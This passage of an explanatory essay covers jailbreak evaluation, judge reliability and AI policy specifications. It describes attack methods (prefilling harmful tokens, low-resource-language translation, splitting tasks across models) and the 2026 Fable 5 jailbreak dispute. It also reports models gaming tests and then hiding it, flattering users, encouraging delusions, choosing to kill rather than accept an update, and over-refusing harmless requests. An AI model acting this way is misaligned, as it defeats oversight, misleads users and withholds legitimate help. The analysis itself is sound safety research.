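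Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that models can disagree because of differences in training or ability, even when the policy is fine. A real contradiction can also go unnoticed if every model happens to resolve it in the same way. They therefore examined the text of the Model Spec itself, in the version of August 2026. They divided it into 405 rules and recorded when each applies and what it requires. Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if there is some realistic situation in which both apply and no reply can satisfy both, even after taking the document's examples and exceptions into account. (If one rule has higher authority, it simply wins.)

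The 405 rules form 81,810 pairs, so Xie and colleagues grouped related rules and used a language model to check each group for conflicts. For every conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation and explain why nothing else in the document resolved it. This produced 13 candidates, of which two human reviewers confirmed five, at a total cost of $55.62. When the researchers instead gave a model the entire document and asked for contradictions, the output listed 16, none of which was real.

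In one confirmed case, a user supplies code with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and reply with only the code. One rule forbids the model to change anything the user didn't ask it to change, and another requires it to produce code that runs. In another, a local law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to mention the omission, while the Model Spec requires it to disclose any such omission. The other three seem more open to argument. For example, a model translating "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for a computer program has to either point out the error or add no comment, but one could read the rule about false premises as applying only to questions. OpenAI responded positively to the findings and began discussing them internally.

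None of the five conflicts involves root-level rules, which have the highest authority, and none would justify writing a weapons guide. The audit covered only pairs of rules with equal authority, so it may have missed other conflicts. But the most dangerous jailbreaks don't seem to depend on such conflicts. In FAR.AI's test, for example, jailbreaks got Grok 4.5 to answer requests that it could recognise as harmful.

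A vaguely worded rule doesn't always leave a gap in the policy, because a judge can sometimes settle a case by asking what the rule is for. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Model Spec's preamble explains how the company balances its goals, which matters when it is unclear how to apply a rule. But OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue those goals on their own, so the preamble can't override a rule that is clear but badly chosen.

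### Harm that no single reply contains

Many rules aren't about individual replies. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, collected 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, financial regulations and the EU's AI Act. Three language models then judged whether an AI assistant could break each one in a single reply or action. A majority of the models said yes for 68% of the rules in the developers' policies (about 82% after correction for errors found by a human expert), but only 25% of those in the financial conduct regulations. Laws often bind the company instead. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are talking to an AI, and reading one reply can't show whether a provider has met that duty.

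Even when a rule does concern replies, the harm may depend on what happens next. Programmers have to find a security flaw before they can repair it, and attackers need to find it too, so a request to fix code, like the one at issue in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, can serve either purpose. Refusing everything an attacker could use also breaks the policy, because developers want their models to help with legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus's filter blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Some larger models also refused to write code using "unsafe", an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller models treated the request as harmless.

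A user can also split a forbidden task into permitted parts, which *LLM Censorship* (2023) calls mosaic prompting. If all the parts are in one conversation, a specification can forbid the last one, because the input x includes everything that came before. If the user spreads them over several accounts or companies, no single input contains the whole task, so each input-output pair is acceptable and a specification made up of such pairs has nothing to forbid.

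Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split tasks between two models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. A strong model that refuses malicious requests did the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model that rarely refuses did the easy but malicious ones. Together they produced hacking scripts, code with security flaws and manipulative tweets far more often than either could alone. The strong model could contribute without giving a malicious reply, so a model can help someone do harm without violating its policy. Jones and colleagues conclude that testers should try combinations of models as well as single ones.

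The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claimed more generally in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. Split tasks support them, since the same reply can be part of a legitimate project or an attack. But a model's properties can still depend on circumstances. Whether a glass breaks depends on how someone handles it, yet some glasses are more fragile than others. Similarly, Grok 4.5 was far easier to break than Claude Fable 5 for attackers with the same aims.

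Whether a model makes the world safer depends on its users, on other models and on what defenders do, but whether it keeps to a rule about its own replies often depends only on the conversation. For example, a wrong sum is wrong whatever anyone does with it, and HaikuBot breaks its rule as soon as it writes three haikus. So Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is a good reason not to treat a clean search as proof of safety, but it isn't a reason to excuse a model that breaks a clear rule.

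### The judge becomes the working specification

Someone or something has to judge whether a reply violates a policy written in ordinary language. In a search with thousands or millions of replies, the judge is usually a program, and the search finds whatever that program flags. In effect, the set of replies the program would flag replaces F(x) as the set of forbidden replies.

Careful human judges also have to decide things the policy leaves open. When Timm and colleagues labelled replies for FAR.AI's test, they counted a reply without specific quantities as a jailbreak if the request hadn't asked for any. They also counted a very short reply if the question needed no more. Both decisions are sensible, but a team that decided otherwise would report a lower jailbreak success rate for the same replies.

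Mistakes by the judge matter more as models improve. Suppose a share π of replies really break the policy, and the judge wrongly flags a share a of the harmless replies and misses a share b of the violations. The share of its flags that are correct is

π(1 − b) / [π(1 − b) + (1 − π)a].

FAR.AI's automated checks had a = 2.3% and b = 23.6%. If those rates stayed the same, the results would be as follows:

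| Replies that really break the policy | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |

The same judge can thus be fairly reliable on a weak model and almost useless on a strong one. But a strong model mostly gives plain refusals, which are easier to judge, so the last figure is probably too pessimistic. FAR.AI also required an attack to succeed on many requests, which protects somewhat against isolated errors.

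Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand in their Best-of-N sampling experiments, because repeated tries give the judge more chances to err. Manual review removed the false successes, but it could undercount real ones. The program usually stopped working on a request once the judge had flagged a reply. If a person then rejected the flag, the request counted as unbroken, even though more tries might have broken it. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, this made the success rate appear to level off when it may still have been rising.

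To measure how much the results depend on the judge, Biroli had two programs check the same 12 million replies from a small Qwen model for harmful content. One flagged 4.4% of them and the other 0.3%. In a separate run of four million replies, people checked samples of what the judges had flagged. For the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 replies flagged by the more readily flagging judge alone were harmful. Anyone relying on that judge would have concluded that the model regularly gave harmful replies to these requests.

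The judges also passed some harmful replies. People checked 96 replies that both judges had passed and found 3 harmful. If that share held for all 3.8 million such replies, the judges missed about 119,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as they caught between them. The true number is very uncertain, because the sample is small and Biroli counted even partial or degraded answers as harmful. Still, a search can greatly exaggerate how often some requests lead to violations while missing most of the violations.

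### How far the judge and the set-up change the results

Several studies from autumn 2026 show how large these effects can be. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), one attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. For one target model, 31 of the 50 final replies just translated the request back into English. The three target models were small or old, but scoring replies only by refusal phrases would produce the same error with any model.

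The number and arrangement of tries also affected which attack looked best. On the older model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests led one based on nested stories by 32 percentage points. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five replies per request, the rewriting attack fell 50 points behind. They also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on replies may not fully explain the reversal.

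Keyword matching is crude, but better judges can disagree almost as much. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the language model that applied them. For one attack, the reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. In one case, a user asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices, the reply explained how to investigate a hacked wallet, and one judge counted it as a jailbreak.

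Davis and colleagues reduced the range to 12 points with a program that uses a language model to infer the request from the reply alone. The program then compares the inferred request with the original and with several decoys, which resemble the original but ask for something slightly different. The reply counts as a jailbreak only if the inferred request matches the original better than the decoy in most comparisons. This method rarely counts a refusal as a success, but it misses jailbreaks whose replies are too incomplete to infer the request from.

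Automated judges can come fairly close to human judgment when they assess replies more carefully. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The best, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers them. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks. JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, was right on 85.5% of the second set, but more than a third of the replies it flagged were not jailbreaks. That set contained no refusals and most of its attacks had failed, so a judge could have high accuracy even if many of its flags were wrong.

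Comparisons between models seem more reliable than the absolute figures. Rhodes and Singer had three judges score the same saved replies for compliance with written policies. One model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the order of the models stayed the same. This helps buyers compare products, but it is less useful to a regulator that wants to cap the rate of violations. A limit of 1%, for example, means little until the regulator also chooses a judge and a number of tries.

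### A test for sorting the findings

OpenAI already sorts some disputed verdicts by cause. While building their test set, Guo and Wolfe wrote example replies, had people label them and compared the labels with an automated grader's verdicts. When the two differed, a reviewer checked whether the error was in the short note on what compliance means, in how the grader had applied it, or in the human label. With a few additions, the same approach can sort the results of a search:

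1. Send the input to the model again several times and save all the replies, to see whether the violation was a rare accident or happens regularly.
2. Show several people the policy, the conversation and the flagged reply, without telling them the judge's verdict. If they agree that the reply is acceptable, the judge made an error.
3. If they disagree, ask each of them which words in the policy decided the matter. If someone missed a fact, correct it and ask again. If they read the same words differently, or say that the answer depends on who is asking, there is a gap in the policy.
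4. If they agree that the reply is a violation, ask them to write one that the policy allows. If nobody can, the policy contradicts itself on this input, which is also a policy gap.
5. If somebody can, the fault is in the model or its filters.

A wrong answer to 2 + 2 reaches the last step, because anyone can write "4". A weapons guide also reaches it, because a refusal would have been acceptable. The code with a syntax error stops at step 4, and the science course without evolution probably stops at step 3. The reply that only translated a request back into English stops at step 2.

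A violation can have more than one cause. A model that breaks a vague rule may also have broken a clear one. To check whether the wording is at fault, the developer can rewrite the rule, train or instruct the model with the new version, and run the same search again. If the violations stop, the wording probably caused them. If they continue, the developer has to improve the model or its filters. Violations persisted in this way in arithmetic and Go, where the rules were clear from the start.

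The test works on one conversation at a time, so it can't detect a task that someone has split between several accounts or companies. The reviewers would correctly find every reply acceptable.

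## What does a found violation show about whether the model is aligned?

If a violation passes every step of the test in the previous section, the fault is in the model. Some people conclude from such a violation that developers can't control what they build, others that models are easy to control, and others that safety training is too shallow. Most jailbreaks are good evidence of gaps in training but weak evidence about any goals a model may have. Violations that nobody tried to cause can be better evidence of what the model learned in training. A service with billions of queries a day will produce some of these even if they are extremely rare.

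### Aligned on which inputs?

Millière defines alignment by behaviour alone, to avoid taking a position on what it would mean for an AI system to have moral values. On this definition, a model is aligned if what it writes fits the norms people have chosen for it, but this leaves open which inputs count.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a model can be harmless in ordinary use and harmful on inputs designed to break it. They call a model adversarially aligned if it stays harmless even on the worst input an attacker can construct. A jailbreak shows that a model isn't adversarially aligned, but it doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

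Carlini and colleagues first used two existing automated attacks to try to make Vicuna, a small model with some safety training, produce a particular offensive word or phrase. The attacks could use the model's internals and change up to 30 tokens, but the better one succeeded at most 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they tested the attacks on problems known to have solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an older and easier target, produce a rare word, then gave the attacks the same task. The better attack solved only 11% of these problems, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Since the attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist, their low success rate on Vicuna doesn't show that it was robust.

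Images were much easier to attack than text, because a program can adjust pixel values gradually but has to swap whole tokens. The attack always produced the offensive text on four small models that accepted images. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better attacks would do the same with text alone, and such attacks existed within a year.

### Who controls a jailbroken model?

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Scott Alexander argued on the blog Astral Codex Ten that the world's leading AI companies couldn't control their AIs. OpenAI had worked hard to stop ChatGPT from giving offensive or dangerous replies, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's replies and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Users still found ways around it, including some that no human would fall for, such as putting a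 request into a computer encoding. Alexander worried less about offensive chatbots than about the lack of any better method for controlling future systems that might run vital infrastructure.

Alexander also thought OpenAI might eventually reach the usual level of computer security, where intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break a product but everyone else uses it as intended. The best-defended models are now roughly at that level. But Alexander thought it would not be enough for an AI whose first failure would be a disaster, or for one that behaved well only while people were watching.

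Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope drew the opposite conclusion in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They wrote that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method", a line the researcher Sam Marks quotes in a comment on *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). In Belrose and Pope's view, developers steer a model by training it and users steer it by writing prompts, so when a user gets a model to write an insult, a person is still deciding what the model does. Marks replied that the developer wanted a model that would never write insults, whatever the input. If a little pressure is enough to make the model write one, the developer has failed to align it, even though the attacker has succeeded in controlling it.

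Both sides agree about what the model did but disagree about whose control matters. For people worried about misuse, the problem is a model that obeys anyone who words a request cleverly. Jailbroken models usually do what a person asked, which is somewhat reassuring if the worry is that an AI will act on its own aims. Prompt injections are less reassuring, because the model follows a stranger's instruction and neither the developer nor the user is in control.

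Another reply, *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, denies that people who worry about existential risk use jailbreaks as an argument. It raises the concern that methods for shaping systems less capable than humans won't keep smarter ones under control. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from a similar point, which OpenAI itself made in 2023. RLHF depends on people being able to supervise the AI, and they won't be able to supervise one that is much smarter than they are. This argument doesn't depend on anyone finding more jailbreaks.

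### Do strange inputs reveal strange goals?

Some people in that community do use jailbreaks as evidence. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose stranger drives happen to produce helpful behaviour under typical conditions. The two behave alike in everyday use, so we can tell them apart only under unusual conditions.

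Yudkowsky and Soares see jailbreaks, and the odd replies that models give to odd inputs, as early signs of a gap between what developers wanted and what training produced. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, and for a long time they did so fairly well. Someone who had watched only prehistoric humans might have thought they wanted as many descendants as possible. Then people invented birth control, and birth rates fell sharply.

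They are right that normal behaviour can't distinguish the two kinds of AI. But a model with no strange goals can also fail on strange inputs. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two other causes. One is competing objectives, where a model's training to be capable and follow instructions conflicts with its safety training. The other is mismatched generalisation, where the model can handle some kind of input but its safety training doesn't carry over to it. The encoded requests that Alexander described are an example of the second. ChatGPT had learned to read the encoding from its general training data, but its safety training had probably included few requests written that way.

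One way to tell these explanations apart is to look at what the violations accomplish. If a model had a strange goal, its violations should tend to serve that goal, whoever was asking. In most jailbreaks, the attacker decides what the reply is about, so the same model will write a phishing email for one attacker and explain how to pick a lock for another. The violations found by Best-of-N sampling also look more like gaps than a stable drive, since the successful inputs had nothing obvious in common and usually failed when the researchers sent them again. A model that steered many different users towards the same result, without any of them asking for it, would be much better evidence of an unintended goal.

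### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

There is direct evidence that safety training can leave gaps of this kind. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(first token of h | x) × p(rest of h | x, first token of h).

Training can make the product tiny by making only the first factor tiny. The model will then almost always refuse, but if something gets it past the first token, it may continue as if it had never had safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found something close to this in two small models of the time, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B.

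The safety-trained Llama and Gemma models began about 96% of their replies to 330 harmful requests with one of a few stock refusal phrases. Before safety training, Llama gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers wrote the first few words of a refusal for it to continue. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85% to 1%. A model trained on a lot of human text has already learned that people who start by refusing usually go on refusing, so safety training could get most of its effect by teaching the opening words.

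Qi and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each model gave to each token of harmful replies before and after safety training. The probabilities differed a lot on the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the safety-trained Llama completed it 42% of the time, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can supply the start of a reply, and in 2024 some commercial services also let users do this.

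Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after the opening of a reply. People who write example replies don't start explaining something dangerous and then refuse halfway through. When a model learns from ratings of its own replies, it soon refuses from the first word, so raters see almost no half-finished harmful replies to mark down. This may also help explain why sending the same request many times can get a harmful reply. If most of the protection is in the first few tokens, one unlikely opening can be enough to get past it.

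The researchers then tried to make the protection deeper. They wrote 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal, and trained Llama further on these examples and on harmless conversations.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful reply | 42% | 3% |
| Supplying 40 tokens of a harmful reply | 57% | 5% |
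| Varying the sampling settings (two sets of requests) | 55% and 84% | 11% and 1% |
| Adding an optimised string of tokens (two sets of requests) | 37% and 66% | 18% and 19% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The optimised strings in the last row come from GCG, a text attack of the kind Carlini and colleagues had predicted. GCG still worked on almost a fifth of the requests after the extra training, so shallowness was a large part of this model's weakness but not all of it.

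Further training also removes shallow protection easily. Six parameter updates on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88%. When Qi and colleagues repeated this kind of training with a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens, the share rose to only about 5%. Both results suggest that most of the protection was in those tokens.

More recent work has found ways to deepen safety alignment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard training method with a staged one on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful reply, the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. Models trained in stages also better resisted attacks that supply the start of the reply.

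*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models register harm even when they don't act on it. Its experiments interrupted replies partway through, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and read the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless replies were easy to tell apart from that state, and more so as the replies got longer. Like Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's test, these models had the information they needed to refuse, but training had not reliably connected it to what they wrote next.

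### Does better behaviour carry over to new situations?

Alignment training against one kind of violation should also reduce other kinds if it teaches the model a general principle, but it will reduce only that kind if it teaches a narrow habit.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports both outcomes in Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores without improving the results of separate audits.

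Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which show that some kinds of training can generalize far beyond the contexts trained on, but not that developers can count on it.

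A developer can learn more from fixing a violation than from finding it. If training on one jailbreak also stops unrelated ones, the model probably had a general weakness that training can correct. If it stops only that jailbreak, the developer has fixed one input and still doesn't know how many others cause violations.

### Violations that nobody tried to cause

Attackers choose unusual inputs, so their successes may not reflect how a model treats ordinary users. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It also lists failures without any attacker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, sometimes cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the values needed to pass the tests or by changing the tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places harder to spot. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update. Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions over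 long conversations, although language models, when asked, readily say that this is harmful.

These cases are better evidence of unintended goals than jailbreaks are, because the model consistently leaned toward behavior that its developer didn't want and its user hadn't requested. In some cases, training may explain why. Passing tests and pleasing users are close to what training rewards, so a model that cheats or flatters may have learned exactly what its developer measured. Yudkowsky and Soares offer two explanations for why a model would encourage a user's delusions. The model may have trouble using what it knows about mental illness six hours into a conversation, or it may be pursuing something other than the user's good, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction. They say that nobody can yet tell which is right.

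Their list also includes an Anthropic experiment in which nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill someone rather than accept an update. No user was attacking the models, but the researchers had designed the scenario, so the finding is better seen as the result of a search than as a sample of ordinary behaviour.

All these models are now old, and the list collects striking cases, so it can't show how common such failures are. OpenAI's tests on everyday prompts found a failure rate of 13% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though many of those lapses would do little harm. Serious violations are presumably much rarer, but popular models answer a huge number of queries.

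Suppose that a serious violation happens once in 100 million queries and that a service answers 2.5 billion queries a day. The expected number of violations is

2,500,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 25 a day.

A test with a million queries from the same users would have a 99% chance of finding no violations. The developer would need about 300 million queries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Violations at a rate of 25 a day may not matter much if they are insults, but they matter a great deal if each one helps a user plan suicide.

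The same 25 violations could come from a one in 100 million chance on every query, or from 25 queries that always produce a violation while the rest never do. Ordinary users face the same average risk either way, but an attacker can reliably cause a violation only in the second case.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to test for

Jones and colleagues forecast the second kind of risk, where a few queries are far more dangerous than the rest. Their method comes from extreme-value statistics, the study of the largest values in a sample and how they grow as the sample gets bigger.

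The developer first estimates p, the chance of a violation, for each query in a test set. This is useful even if no violation occurs, because a query with a chance of one in a thousand is more worrying than one with a chance of one in a billion. Jones and colleagues then convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. For a wide range of distributions, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a simple rule once ψ is high enough:

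log S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The developer fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the most dangerous of n queries, the developer sets S to 1/n and solves for ψ. Converting the score back to a probability gives

−log p = C n^(−c),

where c = −1/a and C is another constant that depends on a and b.

For example, suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a one in a million chance of producing a violation, so −log p is 13.8. If c is 0.5, increasing the number of queries a hundredfold divides −log p by ten, so the worst of 100,000 queries has −log p = 1.38, or a 25% chance of producing a violation. Even if every test query looked safe, developers can therefore use the results to predict that a larger group of users will soon send an unsafe one.

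Jones and colleagues tried this on two Claude models from 2024 and on versions of them from before safety training. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some missed by far more. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. This method's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

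The main limit of Jones and colleagues' forecasts is that the test queries have to come from the same source as the real ones. The forecasts cover people sending many more queries of the same kind, so they don't account for someone who studies the refusals and invents a new kind. They also depend on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can make them inaccurate.

Sometimes even the most dangerous query in a test gives no hint of the rare inputs that matter. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. The paper comes from ARC, whose plan to estimate the risk of catastrophe from a model's internals was described in an earlier section. Wu and Hilton used tiny language models with one, two or four layers and fed them random text in which each token was independent of the others.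 Each method could use at most 65,536 runs to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, found by running 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

One approach, importance sampling, looks for the rare event where it is more likely. A program draws inputs from a new distribution that favours those likely to produce the token, then gives each of these inputs a smaller weight to correct for this. If a group of inputs makes up one in a million ordinary inputs but one in ten of the new ones, each input in the group counts as 1/100,000 of an input. The estimate is right on average, but the program still has to find some inputs that produce the token, which is the same problem an attacker faces, so it can miss a well-hidden trigger.

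The other approach doesn't need to find an example. The program records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the rare token. It then combines the first part of each record with the second part of every record. From 65,536 runs it gets about 4.3 billion artificial records and counts how many would produce the token.

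Importance sampling gave better estimates in these experiments, though both approaches beat ordinary sampling. The other approach combines parts of the model's internal activity, which is valid only if the parts are independent, but it guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that this can bias the estimates when the internal activity isn't normally distributed. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the approach because it might reveal a risk that no search can find.

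Neither approach is close to working on a commercial chatbot. Real prompts aren't strings of independent tokens, and "the next token is t" is a much simpler event than "the reply breaks the policy". The developer would also need a formal description of how users write.

### When the attacker is a training process

So far, a person has usually chosen the inputs or written the program that chose them. But any process that searches for high-scoring outputs also tends to find the scorer's mistakes, even if nobody wants it to. Developers use learned judges throughout training, so this kind of search happens inside their own companies.

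Suppose a judge scores replies well, except that one reply in 10,000 is bad and gets the highest score. If the developer shows users one random reply, this error almost never matters. If the developer generates 1,000 replies and shows the one with the highest score, the chance of showing a bad reply is about 10%. With 10,000 replies the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is almost certain. The arithmetic is the same as in Best-of-N sampling, although there is no attacker here. RLHF has a similar but more gradual effect, because it raises the probability of whatever the judge scores highly.

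Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large model in place of human raters and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When they optimised a language model's replies against a smaller judge, the scores from both the large model and the judge rose at first. Then the large model's scores fell while the judge's kept rising, because the language model was getting worse at the task but better at exploiting the judge.

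Adam Gleave and Euan McLean argued in 2023 that if one AI system trains or supervises another, the system in training is under pressure to exploit its supervisor's weaknesses, much as an attacker would. In the comment on Byrnes, Marks raises the related worry that training may teach a model to deceive evaluators if the reward favours replies that look good to them over replies that are good.

This may also explain one of the oddities that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to alien psychology. They mention that GPT-5 could write terrible prose that other language models rated as delightful. If a language model graded GPT-5's writing during training, we would expect this result without assuming that GPT-5 has strange literary tastes.

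Results like these make robustness important even to people who don't worry about jailbreaks. Training, rather than a clever human, produced the opponent that beat the superhuman Go programs, and a judge made from a similar neural network may have similar blind spots. An agent that keeps trying methods until a monitor allows one is also searching for the monitor's errors, even if it is only trying to finish its task.

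If a developer trains a model until a judge stops finding violations, the model may have stopped breaking the policy, or it may have learned to break it in ways the judge misses. The developer can't tell which happened by using the same judge, so they need a second judge that played no part in the training and doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

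## If zero violations cannot be promised, what can be required instead?

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed over a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the vulnerability before anyone continued using the model, while Anthropic thought the finding was far too minor to justify a withdrawal. They had no agreed way to measure its severity. A regulator could require that attacks take substantial resources or that failures be rare, set deadlines for fixing jailbreaks according to their severity, or limit the estimated harm. Each approach can be misleading, and most work only if the developer still controls the model.

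### The Fable 5 dispute

On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 had much heavier safeguards and went on general sale. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered the model too disruptive to release publicly with any existing safeguards.

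Within days, US officials heard that researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's security team flagged a jailbreak to the White House. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

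On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to apply for a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model (News Times, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security.

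The government said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. CNAS says the order came after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities. But the administration also presented the block as temporary. White House adviser David Sacks hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable 5 would return to general release as soon as possible.

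There is a reasonable argument for fixing a known hole in the safeguards first. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model underneath, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. When a report first arrives, nobody knows how far the hole extends, and a hostile government that found the hole would not report it.

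In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Government and outside testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic suspected that no provider could currently offer perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and argued that withdrawing models over findings like this would essentially stop all new releases across the industry.

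When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. At least eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

Many outside security experts agreed that the finding was minor. Fable 5 had at first refused to review the code, and the researchers needed a manual, multi-step process to get scripts that tested whether a repair worked. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, read the research and said that defenders do this work every day. She called the restrictions "heavy handed". Dozens of other experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable" and pointed out that the order didn't cover a similar OpenAI product.

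Some politicians criticised the process more than the conclusion. Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on AI models might sometimes be justified, but wanted clear rules and consistent standards. A June 18 letter to Lutnick from Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said this new use of export controls raised important questions for the rest of the industry.

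The evidence that the finding was minor is fairly strong, but much of it came through Anthropic, which gave Moussouris the research and ran the comparisons. Anthropic was also less clearly right about whether Fable 5 had broken its policy. After the dispute, Anthropic published a list of uses that includes exploit development among the activities it expects Fable 5 to block. The exploit code was therefore arguably a violation, even if it gave an attacker nothing new. It is harder to say whether this violation mattered enough to justify withdrawing the model.

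Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic says government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

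In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW summarised. Lutnick wrote that the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic says it will also give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, and quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks.

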